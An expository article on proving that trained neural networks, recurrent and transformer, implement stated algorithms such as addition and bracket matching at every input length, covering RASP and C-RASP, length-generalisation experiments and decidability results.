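# Proving that a trained network implements a stated algorithm on inputs longer than any it was trained on

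## What has to be shown for a network to be correct at every length

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the outputs match a set of examples. Networks that process sequences accept inputs of many lengths, and the length of the longest training example is called the training length. Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs longer than that. For tasks with exact right answers, such as arithmetic and bracket matching, one can ask not only for good test scores but also for an all-lengths proof, which shows that the network is correct on every valid input of every finite length.

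Suppose a network trained to add pairs of numbers of up to six digits gets every test sum right. Is it right for all numbers? Say it adds column by column, starting from the units, and stores the carry as a single number. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more sets the stored number to 1, and a column that sums to 8 or less sets it to 0. A column that sums to exactly 9 should leave the stored number unchanged, but the weights are slightly off, so they multiply it by 0.9. The next column treats any stored number above 0.5 as a carry.

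This imaginary network adds all 10¹² pairs of six-digit numbers correctly, because the stored value of a carry never falls below 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It also adds seven-digit numbers correctly. But in 99,999,999 + 1, the carry passes through seven columns that sum to 9, its stored value drops to 0.48, and the network omits the leading 1 of the answer. This failure occurs in about one in 22 million random eight-digit sums, so a million random tests would very probably all pass.

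### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network is one step, repeated. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines it by a starting state h₀, a layer that computes each new state from the old one and the next input symbol, and a layer that turns a state into an output. The state is a list of numbers of fixed size. The definition extends from symbols to strings in two lines:

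- after the empty string, the state is h₀;
- after a string w followed by a symbol u, the state is step(state after w, u).

A network like the adder above uses the same weights at every position, so it has a definite output at every length.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all positions in parallel. Each position holds a list of numbers. A layer first applies attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from positions in the input (in the networks discussed here, only from itself and earlier ones). It then applies the same small function to each position separately. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the input. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes a transformer's repetition as running through its layers rather than along its input.

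The weights in the average come from scores, one for each position. Softmax attention, which real transformers use, makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score, so no weight is ever zero. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among those that tie. Many theorems assume hard attention because it is easier to reason about, but the difference matters more as inputs grow. If one position scores 10 points above each of the others, softmax gives it 99.6% of the weight among 100 positions and about 2% among a million. The model in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counters this dilution. Yang and Chiang (2024) noted in *Counting Like Transformers* that nobody knew whether softmax attention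 could simulate hard attention that averages over ties, or the reverse, so a theorem about one does not automatically hold for the other.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the network is correct on a sample. If a million random tests all pass, we can also say with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way. Guarantees from learning theory often also bound the error rate on inputs from a single distribution. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) works out how many training strings are enough for a transformer picked at random from those that fit the data to have, with high probability, a small error rate. That rate is for strings from the training distribution, which has a maximum length, so the result doesn't cover longer strings.

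A stronger claim is that the network computes the specified function at every length. This means that for every n, and every valid input of length n, the network's output equals the one given by a precise specification. Most work on neural network verification proves something narrower. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which a network has a fixed number n of inputs and the proof covers all inputs in some region of n-dimensional space. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, whereas a test covers one, but those inputs all have the same length.

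The strongest claim is that the network runs a stated algorithm. For a recurrent network this has a compact definition. The algorithm has its own states and its own step; for schoolbook addition the state is the carry, 0 or 1. The network runs the algorithm if there is a map from network states to algorithm states that sends starting state to starting state and satisfies

map(network step(h, x)) = algorithm step(map(h), x)

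for every symbol x and every state h that the network can reach. Stepping and then translating must give the same result as translating and then stepping. The outputs must agree too. If the algorithm is itself correct, the network then computes the right function at every length.

For the faulty adder, the obvious map is "carry if the stored number exceeds 0.5". This map fails when the stored number is 0.53 and the next column sums to 9, because the algorithm still has a carry after that column but the network does not.

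### One function, two algorithms

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still run different algorithms. For example, schoolbook addition passes a carry from each column to the next, which suits a recurrent network. Another method computes each column's carry directly by finding the nearest lower column whose digits do not sum to 9. There is a carry exactly when that column's digits sum to 10 or more. This method suits a transformer with hard attention that selects the latest match, provided that the transformer receives the digits column by column.

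Both methods give 356 + 647 = 1003, but their answers differ if we overwrite the carry into the hundreds column with 0. The hundreds digit becomes 9 in both. In the schoolbook method, no carry then passes to the thousands column, so the answer is 903. The look-back method computes the thousands carry separately, by looking back to the units column, so the answer is 1903.

Interventions of this sort extend the definition to networks with no repeated step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as systems of variables that causally affect one another. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if a map between their variables holds both in ordinary runs and in runs where someone has forced a variable to a new value.

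Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some networks trained on modular addition, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial, run a "Clock" algorithm, while others of similar structure run a qualitatively different "Pizza" algorithm, with the learned algorithm switching sharply as network width and attention strength vary. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds fit one more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of detail at which the algorithm is described.

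A worse problem with the definition is that the map can do the computation instead of the network. A recurrent network could merely store every digit it receives, packed into one very long decimal. A sufficiently complex map could then unpack the digits, do the addition and output the right carry at each step, though the network has added nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a map exists from any network to any algorithm under mild assumptions, one of which is that different inputs leave different internal states. They also fitted such maps to language models with random, untrained weights. On a task of picking the right name to finish a sentence, 100% of swaps of internal values had the effect that the algorithm predicted.

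The usual remedy is to restrict the maps in advance. Geiger and colleagues explicitly include the class of permitted maps in their definition, and describe a trained network for which rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the algorithm. A map that only applies a threshold to one stored number is simpler still. Any claim that a network runs an algorithm should therefore come with its map, so that readers can judge how much of the computation the map itself performs.

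### Induction over length

Induction reduces checking infinitely many sums to proving a starting case and a step. The proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps.

For a recurrent adder, the invariant could be that the hidden state lies in a region R₀ when the true carry is 0 and in a region R₁ when it is 1. The network is then correct on sums of every length if two conditions hold. First, the starting state must lie in R₀. Second, for each carry c and each pair of digits a and b, the network must output the last digit of a + b + c from every state in R_c and move to the region for the new carry. With two carries and a hundred digit pairs, the second condition has 200 cases. Each concerns a single step of a network of fixed size, which is the sort of question that existing verification methods address.

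The hard part is finding the regions. In the faulty adder, R₁ has to contain 1, because a column that sums to 10 or more produces that value. It then has to contain 0.9, 0.81, and so on down to 0.48, which the network treats as no carry. No choice of R₁ works, so the proof fails, as it should for a faulty adder. If a column summing to 9 instead reset any value above 0.5 to exactly 1, R₁ could be the interval from just above 0.5 to 1, and the proof would succeed. No procedure can settle every such question for recurrent networks in general, since Bollig proves that it is undecidable even whether a network accepts any string at all.

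Transformers need a different argument because they have no recurrence along the input. One proves a statement about an arbitrary position i in the first layer, uses it to prove a statement about position i in the second, and continues through the last layer. The number of statements is finite because the number of layers is. But each statement must hold for every i, which for attention means reasoning about an average over arbitrarily many terms.

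### Networks that stop at a maximum length

Some networks have no output for inputs beyond a fixed length, so a proof of correctness can cover only lengths up to that limit. Attention ignores order except for the rule about earlier positions, so many transformers add a position vector to each input symbol. In one common design, these vectors are learned in training and stored in a table p₁, …, p_N. Huang and colleagues define such a transformer only for inputs of length at most N. Symbol N + 1 has no vector, so the network has no output for longer inputs.

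A longer table of position vectors would only raise the maximum length. Huang and colleagues point out that even an infinite table would not help much, because vectors of bounded size within a single transformer can effectively distinguish only a bounded number of positions. Their theory instead considers a sequence of transformers, one for each maximum length, together with an idealised "limit transformer" that has no maximum. The alternative is to use a transformer that has no position vectors, or one that computes them from a formula for every position. Either one at least defines a function on all strings that we can try to prove something about.

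### RASP and C-RASP

To prove that a transformer runs an algorithm, one needs to express the algorithm in a language whose operations resemble the transformer's. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) to be such a language. A RASP program works on sequences as long as the input and has two main kinds of operation. Element-wise operations act on each position separately, like a transformer's per-position functions. For example, [1, 2, 3] + [4, 5, 6] gives [5, 7, 9]. Select and aggregate together move information between positions, as attention does. Select compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and aggregate averages the marked values for each position. If the first position selects the first entry of [10, 20, 30], the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three, aggregate returns [10, 15, 20].

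A RASP program accepts inputs of every length, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes. But Yang and Chiang object that RASP assumes hard attention, allows arbitrary conditions in `select`, and lets the per-position functions compute anything computable. A RASP program may therefore not correspond to any real softmax transformer.

Their replacement, C-RASP, uses information from other positions only by counting. A program is a list of operations, each giving a value at every position i. Some operations give true or false. They test whether position i holds a given symbol, apply "not" or "and" to earlier results, compare two counts, or return the constant "true". The other operations give whole numbers, called counts. The main one, #[j ≤ i] P(j), is the number of positions up to and including i where P holds. The rest add or subtract counts, take the smaller or larger of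 two counts, choose between two counts according to a condition, or return the constant 1. The program accepts a string if its last operation is true at the last position.

Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a softmax transformer with no position vectors and no limit on input length. A converse holds for fixed precision, where the number of bits used in arithmetic does not grow with the input. As Rizvi-Martel and colleagues state it, a C-RASP program of depth k recognises a language exactly when some fixed-precision transformer with k layers does. Depth is how deeply the counting operations nest. The theorem does not bound the program's length.

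### A program for balanced brackets

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, use a program of four rules that accepts a string of square brackets when every bracket has a properly nested partner. With "=" and "<" as shorthand for combinations of the basic comparison, it can be written as follows:

```
Open(i)      := #[j ≤ i] (symbol j is "[")
Close(i)     := #[j ≤ i] (symbol j is "]")
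Violation(i) := Open(i) < Close(i)
Accept(i)    := (#[j ≤ i] Violation(j) = 0) and (Open(i) = Close(i))
```

Here is the program on "" and on "[]]":

| String | Position | Symbol | Open | Close | Violation | Accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
|  | 1 | [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| | 2 | [ | 2 | 0 | no | no |
| | 3 | ] | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| | 4 | ] | 2 | 2 | no | **yes** |
| []] | 1 | [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
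| | 2 | ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| | 3 | ] | 1 | 2 | yes | **no** |

The program accepts or rejects each string based only on the string's last row, so it accepts "" and rejects "[]]". It needs the violation rule to reject "[]][", which has two opening and two closing brackets but whose third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

The proof that this program is correct at every length is short. A string is balanced exactly when it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening brackets. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the program in a step-by-step form that keeps three numbers, all starting at 0, for the opening brackets, the closing brackets and the prefixes with more closing than opening brackets. The invariant is that these numbers equal the true counts for the symbols read so far. The next symbol is either "[" or "]", and the update preserves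 the invariant in both cases. The induction therefore has one starting case and two step cases, even though the counters can grow without limit.

That proof is about the program, which counts brackets. In the compiled transformer of Yang and Chiang, attention computes averages instead. Because they add a start symbol, position i holds Open(i)/(i + 1) and Close(i)/(i + 1). The fractions have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same answer as comparing the counts. At the third symbol of "[]]", for example, the network compares 1/4 with 2/4. As the string grows, the difference made by one bracket shrinks towards zero. Exact arithmetic preserves that difference, but rounding on a computer can lose it.

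C-RASP cannot express the adder. Mark each column *a* if its digits sum to 8 or less, *e* if they sum to 9, and *b* if they sum to 10 or more. A carry leaves the last column exactly when the marks end in a *b* followed by any number of *e*'s, including none. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program recognises those strings, even with some extra information about position. A recurrent network can recognise them by storing one bit, which records whether the last mark other than *e* was a *b*. The difficulty for C-RASP is that the answer depends on that mark and not on how many such marks there were.

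## Where trained networks fail on longer inputs

Real networks that learn to add also fail on longer numbers, usually much sooner than the imaginary adder does. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, taught addition to transformers already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. To make the task easier, they labelled each digit with its place, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". They trained models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on sums of up to 15 digits, and all three scored zero on 20-digit sums.

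Longer training examples helped, though unevenly. After training on up to 50 digits, the 3-billion-parameter model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right, the 770-million one 44.2% and the 220-million one 86.2%. A 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits did not benefit from more data, scoring between 20% and 50% on 60-digit sums whether it had 100,000 examples or 10 million. In one answer, it labelled the places correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38 and then jumped to 10e27, leaving out ten digits.

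Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained language models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. Accuracy was near perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them, and the largest model did little better than the smallest.

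Longer strings usually contain more 1s, so in a follow-up experiment the researchers fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. A model trained on strings with between 10 and 20 of them was always right within that range and no better than chance outside it. It had apparently learned to count the 1s and match the total to an answer, which doesn't work for totals that weren't in its training data. Flipping a stored bit at each 1 would have worked for any number of 1s.

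Scores at the training lengths did not predict how well networks would do on longer inputs. Anil and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and data but different training settings, such as the learning rate. The networks fitted the training distribution about equally well, but their accuracy on longer strings varied widely.

### A one-bit memory

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, used an even simpler task. The input is a series of "write", "ignore" and "read" instructions, each followed by a bit. After "read", the network must output the bit that followed the latest "write". For "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. The carry in addition works the same way, with a column that sums to 9 acting as an "ignore".

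Every training and test sequence in this study had 512 symbols, so it isn't strictly a test of length generalisation. Instead, the study varied the distance over which the network had to remember. One instruction in ten was a write in the training data, compared with one in a hundred in the "sparse" test. A "dense" test had many more writes and reads than the training data.

The researchers trained 10,625 transformers. These could score perfectly on new sequences like those in training and still make occasional errors on both the sparse and the dense sequences. Many changes to the architecture and training reduced the error rate, some by a factor of ten or more, but only training on the rare kinds of sequence came close to removing the errors. A one-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs, using a twentieth of the training data.

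### Short programs as a predictor

Transformers do generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks, usually with 20 runs per setting. They counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right.

| Task | Example | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
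| Counting | 2, 5 → 2 3 4 5 | yes | near perfect at length 150 after training to 60 |
| Most frequent symbol | a b b c b → b | yes | perfect at 10 symbols beyond the training length |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | a c d b → a c d b | yes | perfect at 50 after training to 40 |
| Sorting | 4 12 3 7 → 3 4 7 12 | yes | strong at 50 after training to 35 |
| Copying, repeated symbols | a b a a → a b a a | no | fails |
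| Addition | 54 + 37 → 91 | no | chance level at 5 symbols beyond the training length |
| Parity | 0 0 1 1 1 → odd | no | chance level at 5 symbols beyond the training length |

The programs in the third column are written in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. It allows only small whole numbers, and the only operations on positions are comparing two of them and moving to a neighbouring one. The two copying tasks show why the limit on position operations matters. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original string for the symbol it has just written and output the next one. This search returns several matches when symbols repeat, so the network must compute its exact position in the string.

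Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must express the task, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture is about which tasks transformers generalise on, so even if it is correct, the trained weights may not resemble the program.

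The conjecture is hard to test as stated because RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so failing to write a short program for addition doesn't prove that none exists. Huang and colleagues instead used C-RASP, for which they could prove that certain programs don't exist. They also proved a form of the conjecture for an idealised learner. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that the theorem doesn't establish how long the training inputs need to be.

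Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50, then tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, mostly the same as in the table, the transformers succeeded when a C-RASP program exists for the task and failed when none does. They then tried 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had C-RASP programs, and failed on the four for which they had proofs that none exists. One of the four is the carry language from the previous section, in which the last symbol other than *e* must be a *b*. LSTMs did well on nearly all 17.

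That is a very good record, and standard measures of a language's complexity predicted the results much less well. But the researchers chose their training settings by looking at accuracy on lengths below 100, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 played no part in that choice. They also searched until they found settings that worked. Given how much the settings mattered in the parity experiments, a success here means that a network can generalise when trained with some settings, but an arbitrary training run may not produce one that does.

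A more recent result goes against the conjecture. *StateBench*, a benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), tests whether a network can keep track of variables through up to 64,000 updates. It has four levels:

- each variable gets a value once and keeps it;
- a variable can get a new value, as in x = 4 and later x = 2;
- a new value can depend on the old one, as in x = x + 5;
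- a variable can take its value from another, as when x and y swap.

C-RASP can express every task at the easiest level, so the conjecture predicts success there, but transformers trained on that level failed to generalise. Perhaps the conjecture is reliable at two or three times the training length and less reliable at much greater lengths. It is also vague enough to be consistent with some failures, since it sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict how far a network will generalise or how varied its training data must be.

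### Changing the format or the training data

Changing the input format can help transformers generalise to longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues put matching letters in front of the digits, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7" and the network didn't have to infer which digits belong together. With these letters, transformers generalised on sums of random numbers, whether they wrote the answer from the leading digit or from the units.

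Random sums rarely contain long carries, so the researchers also tried sums such as 381 + 619, in which a carry runs through every column. On 50-digit sums of this kind, most of the networks that wrote the units first got every sum right, provided that they had trained on more than 40 digits. The networks that wrote the leading digit first failed completely once the carries were longer than any in training. Like the imaginary adder, they passed random tests but failed on long carries. When the researchers included many long carries in the training data, these networks generalised too.

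Writing the units digit first doesn't always help. When Nogueira and colleagues tried it, the 220-million-parameter model's accuracy at 60 digits fell from 86.2% to zero. The effect of one formatting choice evidently depends on the others.

The way a transformer represents position also affects how well it generalises. Zhou and colleagues mostly used learned position vectors. When they switched to rotary encoding, a common method that rotates a network's internal vectors by an angle that depends on position, generalisation got worse across the tasks. Huang and colleagues found that networks with no position vectors generalised on the tasks that plain C-RASP programs can solve. Some tasks need extra information about position. For example, no plain C-RASP program recognises even-length strings of *a*'s, but a program that can also tell odd positions from even ones can do so.

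### Writing out intermediate steps

A scratchpad, or chain of thought, splits one long calculation into short steps that a model writes out before its answer. This does not always help on longer inputs. When Anil and colleagues trained models to write out the running parity after each bit, accuracy still collapsed on longer strings. Even the first few steps came out wrong, though the same steps were easy on a short string, because the models had not learned to find the right bit in a longer input.

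Worked examples in the prompt helped much more than this training did. Anil and colleagues gave a 128-billion-parameter model a few short coin-flipping problems with solutions, and it then solved problems of up to 20 flips the same way, with fairly high accuracy.

The content of the scratchpad makes a large difference. For parity, Zhou and colleagues combined a scratchpad with letter hints, and every network that trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfect on strings of 50. But a scratchpad made the results worse for finding the most frequent symbol, because the steps they chose were harder for a transformer than the task itself.

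Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, designed scratchpads around what C-RASP can express. For parity, their network writes "even", "odd", "even" and so on until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, it writes four words and ends on "odd". At each step the network only compares two counts, which suits a transformer, and it never has to find a particular bit.

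Transformers trained up to length 30 with this scratchpad were reliable on parity up to length 60, while those trained with an ordinary scratchpad failed. On a harder task, tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, giving the items unique labels let the network generalize to about 1.7 times the training length. Also recording each change of value improved the results further. These figures come from the best three training runs, which the researchers picked partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse.

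### Looped and recurrent layers

Another approach is to let the amount of computation grow with the task. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a longer problem. *PAR* (2026) describes training such a network so that each pass through the loop corresponds to one step of the task. One test used English descriptions of objects swapping places. After training on up to 16 swaps, the looped network scored 94–96% on 32 swaps and 79% on 64. Ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers scored at most 21% on 64 swaps, where guessing would score 17%.

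Every network scored between 95% and 100% on an existing benchmark for the same task, whose problems all fall within the training range. Those scores could not show which networks would still work at 32 swaps. Looping helped less with determining whether two points in a graph are connected, a problem with no natural sequence of steps.

Recurrent layers also did better than attention on StateBench. Models with layers such as Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, generalised fully on the three easier levels and to a limited extent on the hardest.

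Part of this result was unexpected because an earlier theorem had ruled out parity for networks in which an update can shrink a stored value but can't reverse its sign, as in one version of Gated DeltaNet. That theorem assumes exact arithmetic. The StateBench researchers constructed a network of this type that uses rounding to recognise strings of even length. Rounding can break a network that is correct in exact arithmetic, as the previous section described, but it can also let a network do something it couldn't do in exact arithmetic, so a proof about a real network has to specify how that network rounds.

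### Current language models

Large commercial models still make errors on long sums when they can't run code. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, including that of the 2025 models Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run a short program, but it sometimes didn't use one or copied the result wrongly.

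Two kinds of addition mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model misaligns the two numbers. GPT-5, which mostly makes this mistake, receives digits in groups of three and is more accurate when the number of digits is a multiple of three. In the second, the model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10.

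The carrying errors appear to be independent, each with about the same probability. If that probability is p and a sum has n columns that total 9 or 10, the model avoids these errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 such columns, so a model that gets 1% of them wrong and makes no other errors would answer about 83% of 100-digit sums correctly, but only about 15% of 1,000-digit sums. With any constant error rate above zero, accuracy approaches zero as sums get longer.

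This result shows that these models do not add correctly at every length. To call it a failure of length generalisation in the strict sense, we would need to know the longest sum in their training data.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) has the most recent evidence. It reports that a range of Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well on StateBench's two easier levels, in which each new value is given directly. On the two harder levels, their accuracy falls sharply as length increases, and it is close to zero on the hardest problems.

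A model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) gave language models problems that need from 5 to 50 steps and checked their written reasoning as well as their answers. In 14.5% of the correct answers, the reasoning contained an error. Scoring only the final answers would count these as successes, even though the model did not carry out the algorithm.

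### What tests on longer inputs can prove

One wrong answer refutes the claim that a network is correct at every length. If the weights are fixed and the arithmetic is deterministic, the network will give the same wrong answer every time it receives that input. The refutation applies only to that network, though. Liu and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can perform the flip-flop task with suitable weights, so the errors they found come from the learned weights rather than a limit of the architecture.

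Error-free tests prove much less than failures do. When Liu and colleagues added sparse and dense sequences to the training data, they found no errors in 6 of 25 runs, each tested on more than 300,000 predictions. If those predictions were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that such a network errs on fewer than about one in 100,000 predictions on sequences from the same mix. This bound doesn't apply to sequences of more than 512 symbols. The LSTM's 100 perfect runs don't establish its accuracy on longer sequences either, and the researchers note that recurrent networks might fail over extremely long distances.

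Researchers can also test for signs of a particular algorithm. The obvious way to count from 2 to 5 is to add 1 to the latest number and stop on reaching 5. Zhou and colleagues checked whether their networks did this by giving them random numbers where the count should have been. A network that follows the algorithm should still add 1 to the latest number and stop only after the final number in the prompt. The networks almost always added 1, even on sequences much longer than in training. But some stopped too early, including at lengths they had trained on, and some that had trained only on short sequences failed to stop when they should have. The researchers took the results as support for the idea that the networks had learned the algorithm, but they used these tests because they had "no easy way to formally check" this.

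## Which questions about all lengths can be decided

Finitely many tests can prove a program correct at every length if we already know enough about the program. The standard example is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. A table gives the next state for each state and symbol, and the machine accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. If an automaton with m states and one with n states disagree on any string, they disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves this for two machines with n states each, where the limit is 2n − 2.

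If the specification and the program are both five-state automata that read only 0s and 1s, the limit is eight symbols. There are 511 binary strings of length 0 to 8, so if the two machines agree on all of them, they agree on strings of every length.

The limit can be proved by sorting all m + n states together into groups, where two states share a group if no string of up to k symbols leads one to acceptance and the other to rejection. For k = 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. Each increase in k splits at least one group, until an increase splits none. After that, longer strings cannot split any group, because each symbol takes all members of a group to the same group. There are at most m + n groups, so the splitting ends by k = m + n − 2.

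Finding the error in the faulty adder from the first section requires testing inputs as long as the limit. Because the adder's stored carry shrinks at each column that sums to 9, it has eight states that behave differently: "no carry" and the seven stored values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to 0.53. The correct rule has two states, so the limit is 8 + 2 − 2 = 8 columns. The shortest input that fails has exactly eight columns, one that sums to 10 or more followed by seven that sum to 9. If we only distinguish columns that sum to 8 or less, to 9, and to 10 or more, there are 9,841 strings of up to eight columns. Testing all of them would find the error, which a million random sums would probably miss.

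### Knowing the number of states

These proofs depend on knowing how many states the program has. A machine with 50 states can pass all 511 tests and get every longer string wrong. It runs the five-state specification while counting the symbols, which takes 45 states for lengths 0 to 8, and then switches to five more states that give the opposite answers. So passing the 511 tests proves nothing about how a network handles longer strings until someone shows by other means that the network has at most five states.

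The number format of a recurrent network limits how many states it can have. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each is an automaton with 2^(kD) states. A single 16-bit number gives 65,536 states, so we would need to test every string of up to 65,536 columns to compare such a network with the two-state carry rule. Ten such numbers give about 10⁴⁸ states.

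Instead of testing strings, anyone who has the weights can run the network and the specification side by side and list every pair of states that the two can reach together, which is at most 25 pairs for two five-state machines. This always finishes, so correctness at every length is decidable for recurrent networks with a fixed number of bits, meaning that a single procedure gives the right answer in every case. Bollig's proof that no procedure can decide whether a recurrent network accepts any string at all must therefore rely on numbers of unlimited precision. However, listing the pairs is impractical for a network with 10⁴⁸ states.

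### When a test length exists

Chen and colleagues asked the same question about other kinds of program. They define the length complexity for size c as the smallest length L such that any two programs of size at most c that ever give different outputs do so on some input of length at most L. Such an L always exists because only finitely many programs have size at most c. Each pair that differs has a shortest input on which the outputs differ, and L is the length of the longest of these inputs. But there may be no way to calculate L, or even an upper bound on it.

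They prove that a computable upper limit on L exists exactly when equivalence is decidable, meaning that one procedure can always determine whether two programs of the given kind compute the same function. Both directions have short arguments:

- With a computable limit, we can compare two programs by running both on every input up to that length.
- With a procedure for equivalence, we can go through all pairs of programs up to size c and discard the equivalent ones. For each remaining pair, we try longer and longer inputs until the two programs differ, which must happen eventually. The longest input we needed is L.

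Context-free grammars, the sets of rules that describe the syntax of most programming languages, have no such limit. Whether two of these grammars generate the same strings is undecidable, so no formula, however fast it grows, gives a length at which we can stop testing.

One-layer C-RASP programs do have a limit. Chen and colleagues consider programs that accept a binary string when a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) is greater than d, where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T. If we plot the number of 1s against the length, each program accepts the points on one side of a line. Two programs disagree only between their lines, and that gap may contain no whole-number point until the strings are fairly long. If two programs disagree on any string, they disagree on one whose length is at most proportional to T².

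Most research on transformers studies a simpler question than equivalence: whether a program accepts any string. This is called the emptiness problem, or satisfiability when "yes" means that the program accepts some string. The two questions are equally hard for a language like C-RASP, which has "and" and "not", because we can combine programs P and Q into a third that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree. P and Q are equivalent if the third program accepts nothing. Safety properties often have this form. To check that a network only accepts messages in which every key has a value, we check whether it accepts any message containing a key without a value.

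### An equation inside a counting program

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of transformers with hard attention. The proof encodes a tiling puzzle and needs position vectors that contain both the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. Real transformers don't have such vectors, but *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability without them, for softmax transformers with just two attention layers.

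Yang and colleagues then showed that emptiness is undecidable even for C-RASP, which is weaker than the models in those earlier results. Their proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a procedure that determines whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no such procedure exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

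Take x² + y = 7. The first step is to break it into equations that each set a variable to a constant, add two variables or multiply two variables. No equation may use a variable twice, so x² needs a copy of x, here called p. The number of times a letter occurs then represents the value of that variable. For the solution x = 2, y = 3, the pieces are:

```
e = 0         (nothing)
x + e = p     xxpp
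x · p = z     xxzzpZZPzzpZZP
z + y = w     zzzzyyywwwwwww
w = 7         wwwwwww
```

C-RASP can easily check the constants and sums because it only has to compare counts. For example, the fourth line must have as many w's as z's and y's together.

Multiplication is harder. The program must check that there is one run of z's for each p and that each run is as long as the run of x's. But C-RASP always counts from the start of the string, so it can't measure one run by itself. The capital letters solve this because the number of z's minus the number of Z's returns to zero before each new run. This difference must equal the number of x's at each p and zero at each P. A few similar conditions fix the order of the letters. For instance, the number of p's must always equal the number of P's or be one greater. The program enforces each condition by counting the positions that violate it and checking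 that there are none, as the balanced-bracket program does.

The last step joins the pieces into one string, separated by "$" signs. The program applies each check to its own piece and also requires that each variable occur equally often in every piece whose equation contains it. The program accepts some string exactly when the original equation has a solution, so a procedure for deciding emptiness would solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

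Yang and colleagues show that C-RASP programs of depth two are enough for this. The theorem of Chen and colleagues then implies that such programs have no computable test length. Each program size has a definite length complexity, but no computable function bounds it from above. The same holds for two-layer transformers that can run these programs.

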